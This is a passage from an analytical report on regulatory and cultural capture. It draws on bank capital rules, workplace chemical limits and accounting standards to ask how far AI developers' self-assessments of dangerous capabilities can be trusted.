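The timing of officials' decisions can help to separate the influence of past loyalties from that of future job prospects. The political scientist Jeffrey Cohen studied the US Federal Communications Commission using data from 1955 to 1974. According to Veltrop and de Haan, he found that commissioners who had worked in the industry supported it more throughout their time in office. The economists Lucca, Seru and Trebbi also cite his finding that commissioners who later took jobs in the industry shifted their votes towards it in their final year.

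One would expect identification to produce a lasting difference, although whoever appointed these commissioners may also have chosen them for their views. The shift in the final year looks more like the effect of a career incentive, since there is no obvious reason for identification to grow just before someone leaves. Both could have influenced commissioners at the same agency.

Lucca, Seru and Trebbi (2014), in *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation*, looked for career incentives on a much larger scale. They collected 34,064 online CVs of people who had worked at American banking regulators and tracked their moves from 1988 to 2013. They compared two explanations of the revolving door:

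- Under a quid pro quo, regulators go easy on banks in return for future jobs. Fewer of them should then leave for the private sector when enforcement is strict.
- Under "regulatory schooling", regulators favour complex rules because banks will later pay for their knowledge of them. More people should then both enter and leave regulation when enforcement is intense.

Lucca and colleagues measured enforcement by counting severe actions in each state and year, such as orders to stop an unsafe practice or the withdrawal of deposit insurance. When enforcement increased, more people joined the regulators and more left, though departures rose less. This pattern fits the schooling explanation better than the quid pro quo explanation.

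This evidence is indirect, and Lucca and colleagues call it "admittedly naïve to some extent". State totals cannot show whether a particular bank rewarded a friendly examiner. Banks under investigation may also hire former regulators because they need help with compliance, whether or not anyone made the rules complex on purpose. The sample also includes people who worked at these institutions but never examined a bank.

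Regulatory schooling would make cultural capture in AI harder to detect. If government evaluators favour elaborate technical tests that few outsiders can run, they might do so because they share the developers' idea of rigour, or because expertise in such tests will earn them a good salary later. Under the four tests for cultural capture, career prospects are a material interest, but this interest could lead evaluators to make the rules harder for developers to follow.

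Investors seem to value former regulators. Shive and Forster (2017), in *The Revolving Door for Financial Regulators*, studied executives at American financial firms from 2001 to 2015, when the number of top executives with regulatory experience per firm rose by 24 per cent. On the day a firm announced that it was hiring a former regulator, its shares rose by an average of 0.6 per cent relative to its industry. For board members and the three most senior executives, the rise was 0.8 per cent. Shares did not show a similar rise after other changes among the top three executives.

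For a firm worth $10 billion, 0.6 per cent is $60 million, so investors expected more than an ordinary appointment would bring. But they could have been expecting favours from the agency or an executive who understood its rules, and the share price alone can't show which. It also doesn't show whether the new executive had been lenient while in office.

A larger study also found mixed evidence. Emery and Faccio, in *Exposing the Revolving Door in Executive Branch Agencies*, traced 420,153 people in top positions at 12,869 firms. Firms were more likely to win government contracts after appointing someone who had left a regulator within the past two years, which Emery and Faccio attribute to the person's knowledge. But firms with former regulators were also more likely to renegotiate their simpler contracts, at the government's expense. Expertise is a less likely explanation for this finding,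 because simple contracts should require less special knowledge.

### The same bank under two examiners

Comparing different agencies' grades is usually misleading, because the agencies oversee different banks. A 1994 American act made a fairer comparison possible by letting state and federal examiners take turns examining state-chartered banks, every 12 or 18 months depending on the bank's size. The act was meant to spare these banks two examinations a year. Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues (2013), in *Inconsistent Regulators*, used this rotation to compare state and federal grades from 1996 to 2010. Because the schedule determined who examined a bank next, regardless of its condition, a systematic difference in grades must come from the examiners.

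Federal and state examiners grade banks from 1 (best) to 5 (worst) on the same six criteria, including capital, earnings and management. Federal examiners downgraded banks' overall ratings almost twice as often as state examiners and upgraded them less often. The gap was widest for management, where examiners probably have the most discretion. After federal examinations, banks reported more bad loans, held more capital and earned lower returns.

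State leniency may have led to more bank failures. More banks failed where state examiners were more lenient relative to federal ones, and a bank with a wider gap between its state and federal grades was more likely to fail later. Weak local economies could have contributed to both the leniency and the failures. The 2013 version of *Inconsistent Regulators* states that inconsistency made regulation less effective, while the published version says only that it "may" have.

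Agarwal and colleagues found no support for the revolving door as an explanation. Lucca and colleagues report that state regulators who gave harsher grades lost more staff to the private sector. Agarwal and colleagues found that the main explanation was concern for the local economy, with local unemployment having the largest effect. State agencies also had too little money and too few skilled staff.

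The abstract of the 2012 version of *Inconsistent Regulators* attributed some of the differences to "regulatory capture by industry constituents". How much the two explanations differ is debatable. An official who spares a local bank during a recession may be thinking of the town's jobs, responding to a worried state politician or sympathising with a banker she knows, and unemployment figures are compatible with all three motives.

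The rotation comes close to the first of the four tests, which is whether content stays the same when different people fill the seats. The examiners changed while the bank and the rules did not, and the grades differed. If bank examiners share an outlook, it was not strong enough to make them grade alike. This suggests that who applies a safety test matters as well as who writes it, especially where the test leaves room for judgement.

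However, both sets of examiners used the same six criteria. If a shared outlook had shaped the choice of criteria, comparing the grades would not reveal it. Consumer advocates might have wanted to grade banks on how they treated borrowers, but none were in the rotation.

None of these studies covered people who evaluate AI models, but their methods could. Researchers could put the Dutch questions to staff at a government AI institute, with "AI developers" in place of "the financial sector", and compare the answers with the staff's decisions. They could also send evaluators the same proposed test, attributed to a developer for half of them and to a critic for the rest. If the test got more approval under the developer's name, the evaluators would be responding to the source, though some might have good reason to trust it. Two teams could also assess the same models in rotation, but each team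 would have to design its own tests for researchers to learn whether the teams' training had shaped the choice of test.

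## Case histories from bank regulation

The history of bank capital rules is better evidence than examiners' grades of where a regulator's criteria come from. Capital is the part of a bank's funding that belongs to its owners and absorbs losses before depositors or taxpayers have to pay. Regulators set a minimum, and since the 1990s they have let large banks calculate part of it with their own statistical models of risk, called internal models. A tool that banks had built for their own use thus became an official measure, much as the test did in the invented example of the emergency-call software.

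### How the banks' measure became official

The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision writes international rules for banks. Its members are central banks and supervisory authorities, and none of the banks they supervise has a seat. In April 1993 the Committee proposed a standardised method for market risk, the risk of losing money when the prices of bonds, shares, currencies or commodities move. Two years later it proposed letting banks use their own models instead. The Committee's *Overview of the Amendment to the Capital Accord to incorporate market risks* (1996) describes this as a response to "the industry's request".

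The models calculated value-at-risk. A bank's one-day value-at-risk at 99 per cent is the loss that it expects to exceed on only one trading day in a hundred. The Committee told banks to calculate this every day from at least a year of past prices, and to assume a price shock equal to ten days of trading. The capital a bank needs on day t is then

C = max(V₁, m × A)

where V₁ is the previous day's ten-day value-at-risk, A is the average of the daily figures over the last 60 business days, and m is a multiplier of at least 3. Supervisors also compare the model's figures with the bank's actual results, a check called backtesting. Over 250 trading days, losses should exceed a sound model's one-day figure two or three times. If they do so much more often, the multiplier goes up.

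Banks liked being allowed to use models but disliked the multiplier. Some argued that their models were precise enough to need no multiplier. The Committee disagreed and kept the multiplier at 3. It argued that large price moves are more common than the bell curve implies, that the past can be a poor guide to the future, and that models cannot adequately capture exceptional events. It added that models tend to ignore trading within the day and that they use simplifying assumptions to value complicated holdings such as options.

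Banks won a concession on diversification. The 1995 proposal would have made them add up the figures for separate categories of risk. The final rule let them take account of correlations between the categories if their supervisor was satisfied with the method. Under simple addition, a bank with a value-at-risk of 10 million on interest rates and 10 million on share prices has a total of 20 million. If the two kinds of loss are uncorrelated, the combined figure is √(10² + 10²), or about 14.1 million, so the concession cuts the requirement by almost 30 per cent. In a crisis, when many prices fall together, the true figure may be close to 20 million.

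The Committee conceded less on "specific risk", the risk that an individual bond loses value, for example because its issuer defaults. The banks had offered little evidence that their models captured this risk, so the Committee kept a minimum charge equal to half of the standardised one. The later *Modifications to the Market Risk Amendment*, published by the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which hosts the Committee, imposed the equivalent of a multiplier of four on specific risk until banks could demonstrate that their methods covered it.

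In December 1996 the Basle Committee (1996) reported estimates, based on the actual portfolios of several major banks, that models would generally produce a lower capital charge than the standardised method, even with the multiplier. The Committee considered this appropriate because models gave credit for diversification and the lower charge gave banks a reason to develop good ones. The United States went further than allowing models. The Federal Register's *Risk-Based Capital Standards* (1996) required any bank with significant market risk to measure it with its own value-at-risk model.

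### What the formula does

If gains and losses on different days are independent and equally variable, their variances add up, so the typical size of a loss grows with the square root of time. A bank with a steady one-day value-at-risk of 10 million therefore has a ten-day value-at-risk of 10 × √10, or about 31.6 million. Because the daily figure is steady, the 60-day average of the ten-day figure is also 31.6 million. The bank must hold three times that average, about 95 million, as capital.

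Now suppose markets become calm and the measured volatility halves. The one-day figure falls to 5 million, the ten-day figure to 15.8 million and the requirement to about 47 million. The bank can double its positions without needing more capital than it started with, although nothing has happened to make a crash less damaging. The Committee required at least a year of data partly because a shorter period might coincide with an unusually long calm and give a very low measure of risk, but calm periods can last longer than a year.

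The formula also reacts slowly when markets turn. If the bank's ten-day figure doubles from 31.6 to 63.2 million and stays there, the average of the last 60 days hardly changes at first, and the next day's requirement rises only from about 95 to 96 million. The requirement takes 60 business days to reach 190 million.

Value-at-risk also doesn't measure how large the losses are on the worst days. Two banks can both have a one-day figure of 10 million, though one would typically lose 12 million on its worst days and the other 500 million. Multiplying the figure by three gives 30 million, which would easily cover the first bank's typical loss on those days but only a small part of the second's. The multiplier also adds no protection against a risk that the model puts at zero.

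This happened on a large scale with certain highly rated investments built from pools of debt, many of them mortgages. In 2009 the GAO, the US Congress's audit office, reported that several large banks had written off billions of dollars on them. Some regulators said the losses far exceeded the minimum capital implied by the banks' models. The positions were often small compared with a bank's total assets but used up much of its capital.

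### The standing of the economists

Kwak applies his argument about status to value-at-risk. By the 1990s, financial economics had become a branch of applied mathematics. Regulators who might not understand the mathematics had to choose between an old approach that everybody knew was wrong and a new one that was untested in practice but backed by famous economists.

Kwak's example of the old approach is the rule that treated all mortgages as exactly half as risky as all commercial loans. That rule applied to lending, whereas banks first used value-at-risk officially for trading, where the alternative was the standardised method of 1993. His argument could still hold for trading, but the choice there was less one-sided than he makes it sound.

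He also names no official who adopted value-at-risk because a famous economist had endorsed it. The Committee published five reasons to distrust the theory in its own paper and then tripled the theory's results, which suggests more independence than he allows for. But the Committee and the banks argued mostly about the multiplier, the length of the data and the treatment of correlations. They largely agreed on measuring a percentile of a bank's losses, estimated from recent prices. If prestige had an influence, it was probably on that choice of measure.

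### From trading to lending

The Committee's first agreement, Basel I (1988), covered the risk that borrowers fail to repay. It sorted assets into groups with risk weights of 0, 10, 20, 50 or 100 per cent. A bank had to hold capital equal to 8 per cent of its weighted assets, so an ordinary company loan of 1 million, with a weight of 100 per cent, required 80,000 in capital. A loan to a risky company required no more capital than a loan to a sound one but paid more interest, which gave banks a reason to prefer risky companies.

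Basel II, introduced in 2007, was meant to remove that incentive. Banks could keep fixed weights or, with their supervisor's approval, calculate weights from their own estimates, most importantly of the probability that a borrower would default within a year. Under the advanced version, they also estimated how much they would lose in a default. A large bank might use more than a hundred models for these estimates, with thousands of parameters.

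Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2021), in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, studied what happened to these estimates in Germany. Of the 1,603 banks in their data, 45 applied to use their own models, and these made about half of the loans. The 45 banks moved to the new system one portfolio at a time, because supervisors had to approve each set of models and did not have the staff to examine them all at once. For several years, the same bank therefore had some loans whose capital requirements depended on its own estimates and others whose requirements did not, and it had to report default probabilities for both.

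The two groups of loans compare as follows for 2008 to 2012:

| | Capital depends on the bank's estimate | Capital does not depend on it |
|---|---|---|
| Average estimated probability of default | 1.8% | 2.6% |
| Actual yearly default rate | 2.1–3.0% | 1.9–2.6% |
| Average risk weight under the model formula | 49% | 59% |
| Average interest rate | 8.8% | 7.9% |

The estimates that determined capital were too low in every year. Yet banks charged these borrowers more interest, which suggests that they knew the loans were risky. Behn and colleagues calculate that banks would have needed €34.7 billion (76 per cent) more capital for these loans if they had used actual default rates.

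The two groups might have contained different kinds of borrowers, so Behn and colleagues also looked at companies that borrowed from two of the 45 banks at once, with one loan already under the new system and the other still waiting for approval. Both banks estimated the chance that the company would default within a year. The estimate was 22 to 29 per cent lower for the loan under the new system, where it affected the bank's capital requirement. For a typical borrower, that reduces the requirement by 12.5 to 17.5 per cent.

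Supervisors approved models roughly in order of quality, which makes it less likely that banks moved their most optimistic models to the new system first. The approved models were better at separating companies that later defaulted from those that did not, but they still underestimated the overall level of risk.

The gap was also widest where banks had the most to gain. Estimates for the same company in the same year were lower at banks that were short of capital and at banks whose business was mainly lending. The underestimate was greatest for apparently safe companies, because the formula is steepest there, so a small reduction in the estimate saves the most capital. It was also larger under the advanced version, which gave banks more discretion.

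All of this could happen without anyone falsifying a figure. When an existing loan moved to the new system, its estimate did not change significantly. But the error was larger for loans made in the year after the reform than for loans made the year before, by about 0.8 percentage points in 2009 and 1 point in 2010. Behn and colleagues compare this to Goodhart's law, which says that a measure becomes less reliable once people have a reason to aim at it. They think the most natural explanation is that banks used their discretion to lower their requirements, though they accept that others are possible.

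The German study provides more evidence about the banks than about whether their supervisors were captured. It shows that material interest can bias a measurement even when officials approve every model in advance and require yearly checks. It doesn't show what those officials believed. They may have trusted the models too much, or they may have had doubts but couldn't find a fault among thousands of parameters.

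### The programme for investment banks

American investment banks were allowed to use internal models under a separate rule, *Alternative Net Capital Requirements for Broker-Dealers*, which the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted in 2004. It let firms that trade securities use mathematical models to calculate part of the capital they needed. The SEC's *Comments on Proposed Rule* includes submissions from Bear Stearns and Lehman Brothers. In return, a firm's parent company agreed to let the SEC supervise the whole group. Joining was voluntary, and a firm could leave. Kwak writes that the SEC hardly used its new powers.

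After Bear Stearns collapsed in March 2008, a senator asked the SEC's Office of Inspector General to investigate how the agency had supervised the bank. *SEC's Oversight of Bear Stearns and Related Entities* (2008) found that the bank had met the capital and liquidity requirements of the agency's new supervision programme. SEC staff knew that the bank's holdings of mortgage securities exceeded its own internal limits and that it had borrowed heavily, but they did not make it reduce either. The programme set no limit on borrowing, whereas the older rules had required a firm to keep its debt below 15 times its net capital or meet a different minimum.

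SEC staff had also learned of problems with Bear Stearns's models. The bank did not review its mortgage models on time and was unable or unwilling to update them as conditions changed. It had too few risk managers, some of whom lacked expertise in mortgage securities, and they worked so closely with the traders that their independence was in doubt. The SEC had approved the bank's entry to the programme before finishing its inspection.

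The Inspector General did not claim that these failures caused the collapse. According to the GAO, the responsible SEC division called the report fundamentally flawed and its conclusions unrealistic. SEC staff also told the GAO that their reviews of the five firms had led four to change their capital calculations, so the staff did not accept every figure they received.

A shared outlook could explain why officials saw warning signs and did not act on them, but so could the design of the programme, since a supervisor has little leverage over a firm that is free to leave. The Inspector General's findings fit both explanations. Separating them would require knowing what officials said to each other when they decided to leave the mortgage holdings alone. It would be evidence of a shared outlook or of deference if they thought the bank understood its own risks best. If they feared losing the bank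 from the programme, the explanation would be the supervisor's lack of leverage.

### The New York Fed's supervisors

A review of another regulator, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, gives some evidence about how its officials talked to each other. In 2009 the New York Fed's president, William Dudley, hired David Beim, a former professor at Columbia Business School, to examine how it supervised banks. According to Central Banking's *New York Fed consultant slams bank's 'intensely deferential' regulatory culture*, Beim accused it of discouraging independent thinking and of being "surprisingly bland in enforcing its rules against big banks". He said employees who spoke out were "frequently hammered down".

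People often cite Beim's report as evidence of cultural capture, and it reveals more about how a regulator's staff think and behave than capital figures do, or even surveys in which supervisors rate their own loyalties. But deferring to the boss is different from agreeing with the banks. An examiner in an office that punishes dissent may see a bank's faults and keep quiet to protect her career. The bank benefits either way, but protecting people who speak up is a remedy for silence and would do little in an office where examiners sincerely trust the bank. Beim was also an outside consultant giving his impression of the culture, and he did not compare the New York Fed's decisions with those of a regulator whose staff dissented more.

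New rules did not end concerns about the New York Fed. At a U.S. Senate hearing six years after the crisis, the opening speaker described reports from former employees suggesting that it was back to "business as usual". These were allegations, but they fit Beim's view that the problem was how people worked together.

### Did lobbying work?

Studies of the Basel Committee disagree about how much influence banks had. Lall (2009) argues that Basel II was an underlying cause of the financial crisis and that it failed because of regulatory capture. One way banks could capture regulation is by joining the discussion early and shaping decisions that become hard to reverse once everyone has built on them.

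Young (2010), in *Private sector influence and the international political economy of banking regulation*, studied the banks' campaigns on Basel II between 1998 and 2004 one by one. He published the results in a journal article, *Transnational regulatory capture* (Young, 2012), which drew on archives and interviews with participants. He found that lobbyists had unprecedented access to the rule-makers but often failed to get what they wanted. Their influence sometimes made the rules stricter.

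Young's evidence, like the Committee's refusal in 1996 to drop the multiplier, counts against the simple view that access to regulators produces results. It is weaker evidence against the theory that bankers and supervisors shared an outlook. Banks campaign to change a draft, so counting their successful campaigns measures their influence over what was still in dispute. If bankers and supervisors already agreed that a bank's own model was the right basis for measuring its risk, nobody needed to campaign for it, and the agreement would not appear in the count.

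*The Political Economy of Financial Regulation* (Haselmann, Sarkar and colleagues, 2022) compares leaked records of regulators' positions in the negotiations on Basel II and its successor, Basel III, with the public positions of banks in the United States, Britain, Germany, France and Japan. A regulator was 30 per cent more likely to oppose a proposal if its country's largest banks opposed it. The effect was stronger where the proposal would hurt those banks more than their foreign competitors. Small banks had no such influence, even in countries where together they had a larger share of the market. Since the Basel Committee decides unanimously, one country's resistance can be enough to weaken a proposal, and 11 of the 30 issues ended in some dilution or long delay.

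Regulators who had once worked at a large bank supported the big banks most. Haselmann and colleagues see this as evidence for the theory that private interests drive regulation, although they say they cannot clearly rule out other explanations. A former job at a bank might have left an official with friends in banking, a banker's outlook, or hopes of returning.

### Expected shortfall and the output floor

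After the crisis, the Committee changed both the risk measure and how much discretion it left to banks. In 2016 it decided to replace value-at-risk for trading with expected shortfall, the average loss across the worst 2.5 per cent of outcomes, which rises with the size of those losses. When losses follow a bell curve, the two measures are almost equal, with expected shortfall at 2.34 standard deviations and the old 99 per cent value-at-risk at 2.33. They differ when extreme losses are more common than the bell curve implies, which was the first weakness the Committee had listed in 1996.

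The other change, agreed in 2017, limits how far a bank can lower its capital requirement by using its own models. Under the output floor, a bank's total risk-weighted assets cannot fall below 72.5 per cent of what the standardised methods would give. If the standardised methods give 100 billion and the bank's models give 55 billion, the bank must use 72.5 billion. The floor reduces what a bank gains from optimistic models, though it does not improve the models themselves.

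National interests shaped this reform too. Haselmann and colleagues quote Andreas Dombret, then head of bank supervision at Germany's central bank, calling output floors "a reasonable approach" in October 2015. In November 2016 he named "not introducing an output floor" as one of two essential German aims. He might have changed his mind after learning more about the effects of a floor, but a floor would also have been costly for Germany's largest bank.

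Governments have taken years to put these changes into law. The European Union began phasing in the output floor in January 2025 but postponed the new trading rules until January 2027. Britain chose January 2027 for most of its version and 2028 for the part on internal models for trading. US regulators proposed in 2023 to stop large banks from using their own models to set capital for lending, but never adopted the proposal. So in December 2026, thirty years after the original amendment, large European banks can still calculate their trading capital from value-at-risk, although regulators have added safeguards, such as a second calculation based on a period of market stress.

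### Seats, money or outlook

Seats explain very little here. Banks had none on the Basel Committee, and their preferred measure became official anyway.

This is an extreme case of the third test, in which content follows industry practice although industry is in the minority. It is consistent with a shared outlook, but also with persuasion, because the older rules were crude and the Committee gave reasons for its choice. The Committee also had an alternative, a standardised method that it had written itself and kept for banks without models. Information capture probably played a part, since the banks had the models, the data and the staff, and supervisors could check a model much more easily than build one.

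The second test is whether people with the same training decide alike regardless of their ties. Here the evidence favours material or national interest. The officials in Basel had broadly similar expertise, but they disagreed about particular rules, and their positions tended to follow those of the big banks at home. Officials within the same country also disagreed. The GAO reports that officials at the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which pays depositors when an American bank fails, worried that the advanced methods of Basel II could require substantially less capital than Basel I. The agency has good reason to be cautious, whatever its economists' training, because it has to pay when banks fail.

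Evidence for the fourth test, whether a view persists where no money is at stake, is mixed. Some academics who supported the models had nothing obvious to gain from them, but economists had been writing about the problems of risk-weighted capital since at least the mid-1990s, and Raghuram Rajan's general warning about finance in 2005 changed little. The crisis did change the Committee's mind about value-at-risk, as happens when evidence persuades people, but this took enormous losses and most of a decade. Even then, the Committee replaced one statistic with another and kept the principle that a bank may measure its own risk.

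A shared technical outlook, partly justified by the evidence, seems to have led regulators to accept internal models. Material interest then strongly influenced what the models produced and how hard national regulators defended them. Kwak's more specific claim, that economists' prestige swayed officials, is plausible but has the least evidence.

### What carries over to AI

In AI, as in banking, the regulated company often builds the tool that measures its own risk. A developer that tests its own model for dangerous abilities is in a similar position to a German bank estimating a borrower's chance of default. If a high result means costly safeguards or a delayed release, the developer has an incentive to make the many small choices in a test in ways that keep the result low. The German study suggests looking for bias where the incentive is greatest, for instance in results just below a capability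 threshold, or at companies that a delay would hurt most.

Some of the remedies could apply to AI too. Like the output floor, a regulator's rule might require basic safeguards for every large model, whatever the developer's tests show. A safety margin on a test score is less reliable. Requiring safeguards at half the dangerous score, for example, helps if the test measures the right ability imprecisely, but not if the test leaves out a danger, just as tripling value-at-risk did nothing about losses the models had missed.

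The main difference is that banks have loss data. For 2008 alone, Behn and colleagues could compare estimates with outcomes for 51,332 lending relationships under the banks' own models. Trading models produce a result every day. Everyone also agrees on the unit of measurement, which is money, and on what counts as a default.

Nothing comparable exists for the worst harms that AI might cause. Suppose a developer puts the yearly chance of a catastrophe at 1 in 1,000 when it is really 1 in 100. The chance of getting through 20 years without one is 98 per cent at the first rate and 82 per cent at the second, so 20 years without a catastrophe would do little to show which rate is correct. The German banks' estimates were off by a much smaller factor, and it took tens of thousands of loans to show it. Lesser AI incidents are more frequent and can provide some data, but someone has to decide how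 they relate to a catastrophe, and that judgement is open to the same pressures as the test itself.

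## Case histories from workplace, accounting and software standards

Committees outside finance have also had to set limits with little data on harm. One set limits for chemicals in factory air, and companies influenced it mainly through the data they supplied or withheld. American accounting rules provide a different comparison because the people who write them give up their jobs in industry before they start. In a 2007 dispute over a software format, a company's business partners joined a national committee shortly before it voted.

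### Limits for chemicals in factory air

The American Conference of Governmental Industrial Hygienists is a voluntary association with no formal tie to government, despite its name. Since 1946 one of its committees has published threshold limit values for chemicals in workplace air. The association describes these as concentrations it believes "nearly all workers" can breathe day after day without adverse effect. After Congress passed a workplace safety law in 1970, the federal government adopted almost the entire 1968 list as enforceable limits. West Germany, Britain, Japan and many other countries based their own lists on the association's.

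The committee depended on companies for information. Castleman and Ziem (1988) explain in *Corporate Influence on Threshold Limit Values* that the United States had no federal regulation of hazards in general industry before 1971. State agencies had few staff, and university specialists relied on industry for research money and for their students' jobs. Companies held most of the data on exposure and illness, and no law made them share it. In 1969 the committee's chairman, the government toxicologist Herbert Stokinger, complained that companies contributed very little.

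Castleman and Ziem, two independent consultants, reviewed the committee's published justifications for just under 600 chemicals. They judged that unpublished company communications were important for 89 of the limits and the only basis for another 15, together more than a sixth of the list. They tried to obtain the original communications but found far fewer than half. One justification cited observations in the rubber industry that zinc stearate dust had done no harm over many years. The company behind this statement had thrown away the correspondence and said there had been no organised study of the workers.

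Company scientists also helped write the limits. The committee brought in toxicologists from Dow Chemical in 1970 and an industrial hygienist from DuPont in 1972. They were officially nonvoting consultants, but the committee gave them primary responsibility for many of their own employers' products. Dow's Theodore Torkelson handled vinyl chloride, a gas used to make plastic, and DuPont's James Morgan handled dimethyl sulfate, which no other American company made.

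Torkelson had influenced the vinyl chloride limit even before he joined the committee. In 1961 he and two colleagues published animal tests that showed effects at 100 parts per million (ppm), and they recommended lowering the limit from 500 ppm to 50. When the committee considered doing so, Stokinger met 50 company representatives, who told him that industrial experience suggested 50 ppm might be too low. Torkelson then advised waiting for more experience. The committee did so, and set the limit at 200 ppm in 1971. Three years later it emerged that vinyl chloride workers had died of a rare liver cancer, and that 50 ppm could cause similar tumours in animals. The federal regulator set a limit of 1 ppm. The industry met it and soon returned to growth.

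Torkelson's training can't explain why he first recommended 50 and then advised delay. He may sincerely have come to give factory experience more weight than animal tests, but his employer also made the gas. Another committee member, the Massachusetts official Hervey Elkins, complained in 1975 that industry representatives often recommended limits "much above the action levels used in their own plants". His complaint supports a material explanation for at least some of the industry's advice. People who sincerely thought a level was safe would have less reason to keep their own workers well below it, although companies also like to leave a margin to avoid breaching a limit by accident.

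In a later article, *American Conference of Governmental Industrial Hygienists*, Castleman and Ziem (1994) quote a 1966 DuPont memo on the importance of reporting data to the committee, particularly where DuPont felt that a limit was "too low". Carpenter and Moss's definition of capture requires deliberate action of this kind. But the committee had asked companies for data, and a limit can really be too low, so the memo alone does not prove that DuPont misled anyone.

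The committee was also poorly equipped to check what it received. In the 1980s its budget was $30,000 a year, mostly spent on travel and lodging for meetings, and its members worked unpaid. Egilman and Reinert, in *The Origin and Development of the Asbestos Threshold Limit Value*, blame the weakness of the asbestos limit on scientific indifference as well as corporate influence.

### What the limits measured

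Roach and Rappaport (1990), in *But They Are Not Thresholds*, compared the limits with the studies of people that the committee itself had cited. They looked for studies that reported both how much of a chemical a group had breathed and how many of its members had suffered the effect that the limit was meant to prevent. They did this for two editions of the committee's justifications:

| | 1976 edition | 1986 edition |
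|---|---|---|
| Groups with usable data | 158 | 72 |
| People affected at or below the limit | 17% | 14% |
| r² between exposure, as a multiple of the limit, and share affected | 0.005 | 0.17 |
| r² between the limit and the exposures in the cited studies | 0.26 | 0.61 |

If the limits marked the level at which harm begins, the share of people affected should have risen as exposure passed them. The 1976 data showed essentially no such relationship. The limits followed the exposures in the studies much more closely, and a typical limit was within a factor of two of the average reported exposure. Roach and Rappaport concluded that the committee had chosen levels it thought industry could achieve at the time.

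The correlation between limits and exposures also has more innocent explanations. Very poisonous chemicals tend to have both low limits and low concentrations in factories. In some of the studies, researchers chose the concentrations to which they exposed volunteers, so those concentrations are not evidence of industrial practice. For the 1986 edition, Roach and Rappaport used only references that seemed to include exposures at or below the limit, which may have strengthened the correlation.

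They also compared the committee's stated aim for 28 substances with the findings of the studies it cited, and this evidence is harder to dismiss. For 21 of the substances, researchers had already reported adverse effects below the limit. The committee had set the limit for acetaldehyde at 100 ppm to prevent "excessive eye irritation", although most volunteers in one of its references had irritated eyes at 50 ppm. It believed that 25 ppm of benzene was low enough to prevent serious blood changes, but in a study of rubber-coating workers exposed to an average of 18 ppm, 6 out of 47 had low haemoglobin.

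Stokinger replied to critics that in more than 40 years no serious health effects had occurred where exposures stayed at or below the limits. The association had also never promised to protect everyone, and warned that a small percentage of workers might feel discomfort at the limit and a smaller percentage might become ill. Many of the effects Roach and Rappaport counted were mild, such as a sore throat, and half of the groups in the 1976 data had about ten members or fewer. Still, one person in six or seven is a large share to exclude from "nearly all workers".

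The two sides partly disagreed about what a limit was for. In 1968 Stokinger had defended limits based on a decade or two of industrial experience because they were "realistic" and avoided "wasteful over-engineering of plant processes". The committee had acknowledged as early as 1948 that it was balancing health against cost. That is defensible, but a factory worker who read the official definition would not have known that the limit already took cost into account.

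A limit can end up reflecting existing practice without anyone intending it. Suppose that most factories keep a solvent at about 80 ppm and report no complaints, and a committee with no better data sets a limit of 100 ppm. The factories have little reason to go lower. At the next review, the data come from workers exposed to about 80 ppm, so the limit again looks realistic. Nobody finds out whether workers would have been healthier at 10 ppm. If factories have trouble meeting a limit, a committee may even raise it. In 1957 one committee raised the limit for lead from 0.15 to 0.20 milligrams per cubic metre, and in later justifications it noted that many industries had found the lower figure difficult to achieve. An AI risk threshold could develop in the same way if the people setting it started from what current models and safeguards already achieve.

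Better data would have changed some of the limits, since the committee sometimes responded very quickly to new information. In early 1968 it was considering lower limits for two lead compounds used in petrol. On 1 April a DuPont employee reported that workers exposed above the existing limits had roughly normal amounts of lead in their urine. The committee met over the next two days and raised one limit by a third and doubled the other. Castleman and Ziem found no written version of the report, which was apparently made by telephone. But more data would not always have helped, because for many chemicals the committee already cited studies that reported harm below its limits.

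West Germany's commission on workplace chemicals lowered its limit for dimethyl sulfate to 0.01 ppm in 1971, after German researchers had linked the chemical to cancer. The American committee knew of the German work, but in 1977 it chose a limit ten times as high. By the mid-1980s the Germans classed 17 substances as human carcinogens and the Americans 11. On the first of the four tests, the content of the standards changed with the committee's membership. This counts against the idea that toxicologists' training alone produced the American limits, though national policy may also have contributed to the difference.

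A new committee did not help immediately, however. West Germany had adopted the American values in 1955, and its experts concluded only after going back to the evidence that fewer than 10 per cent of their limits rested on sufficient animal tests and field experience.

### Accounting rules and their authors' careers

The Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB) writes the accounting rules for American companies. According to the SEC Historical Society, it replaced a board whose members were volunteers and held full-time jobs in private practice or industry. Since 1973 FASB's members have been full-time employees. Lugo's *FASB Chair Hopefuls Face a Conflicts Test Tougher Than Congress* reports that candidates may now also have to sell investments that could look like a conflict of interest. Researchers can therefore study how past careers influence members who no longer draw a salary from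 industry, although some may hope to return to it.

Allen and Ramanna (2013), in *Towards an Understanding of the Role of Standard Setters in Standard Setting*, examined 149 draft standards from the Financial Accounting Standards Board between 1973 and 2007. They collected the career histories of all 39 people who had served on the board, and of the 41 commissioners of the SEC, which oversees it. They asked whether members' backgrounds predicted how a draft balanced reliability and relevance.

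Relevance and reliability often conflict. If a company records a building at the price it paid 30 years ago, anyone can check the figure against a receipt, so it is reliable. But an investor would probably find today's market value more relevant. Accountants call this fair value, and it may be little more than an estimate if nobody is selling a similar building. Allen and Ramanna expected former bankers and investment managers to prefer relevance, and former auditors to prefer reliability, because auditors can be sued over clients' unreliable accounts.

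To avoid judging the drafts themselves, Allen and Ramanna used 908 letters that the largest audit firms had sent to the board about them. They assumed that an auditor who felt strongly about a problem would mention it early. If a letter warned that a draft would make accounts less reliable, its score was

s = 1 − w/n

where n is the number of words in the letter and w is the position of the first relevant use of "reliable" or a related word. A letter of 2,000 words that raised the problem at word 200 would score 0.9. A letter that never raised it scored zero. Allen and Ramanna calculated a second score in the same way for letters that expected a draft to make accounts more relevant.

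Both scores were higher when more of the board came from investment banking or investment management. On a scale from 0 to 1, a one-standard-deviation increase in these members' share was associated with a rise of about 0.05 in the reliability-loss score and 0.03 in the relevance score. These increases were small on that scale, but they equalled 74 and 73 per cent of the average scores, which were only 0.07 and 0.04 because most letters raised neither point.

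Allen and Ramanna found no clear effect of a background in auditing. Boards with more donors to the Democratic Party tended to propose standards that auditors considered more reliable and less relevant, but this association disappeared when the analysis also included members' careers. The result for finance was more robust. It held when Allen and Ramanna left out each board member in turn, so no single member was responsible for it. It also held when two experienced assistants, who did not know the purpose of the study, graded the drafts in place of the auditors. However, the assistants' relevance score only counted the ways a draft used fair value.

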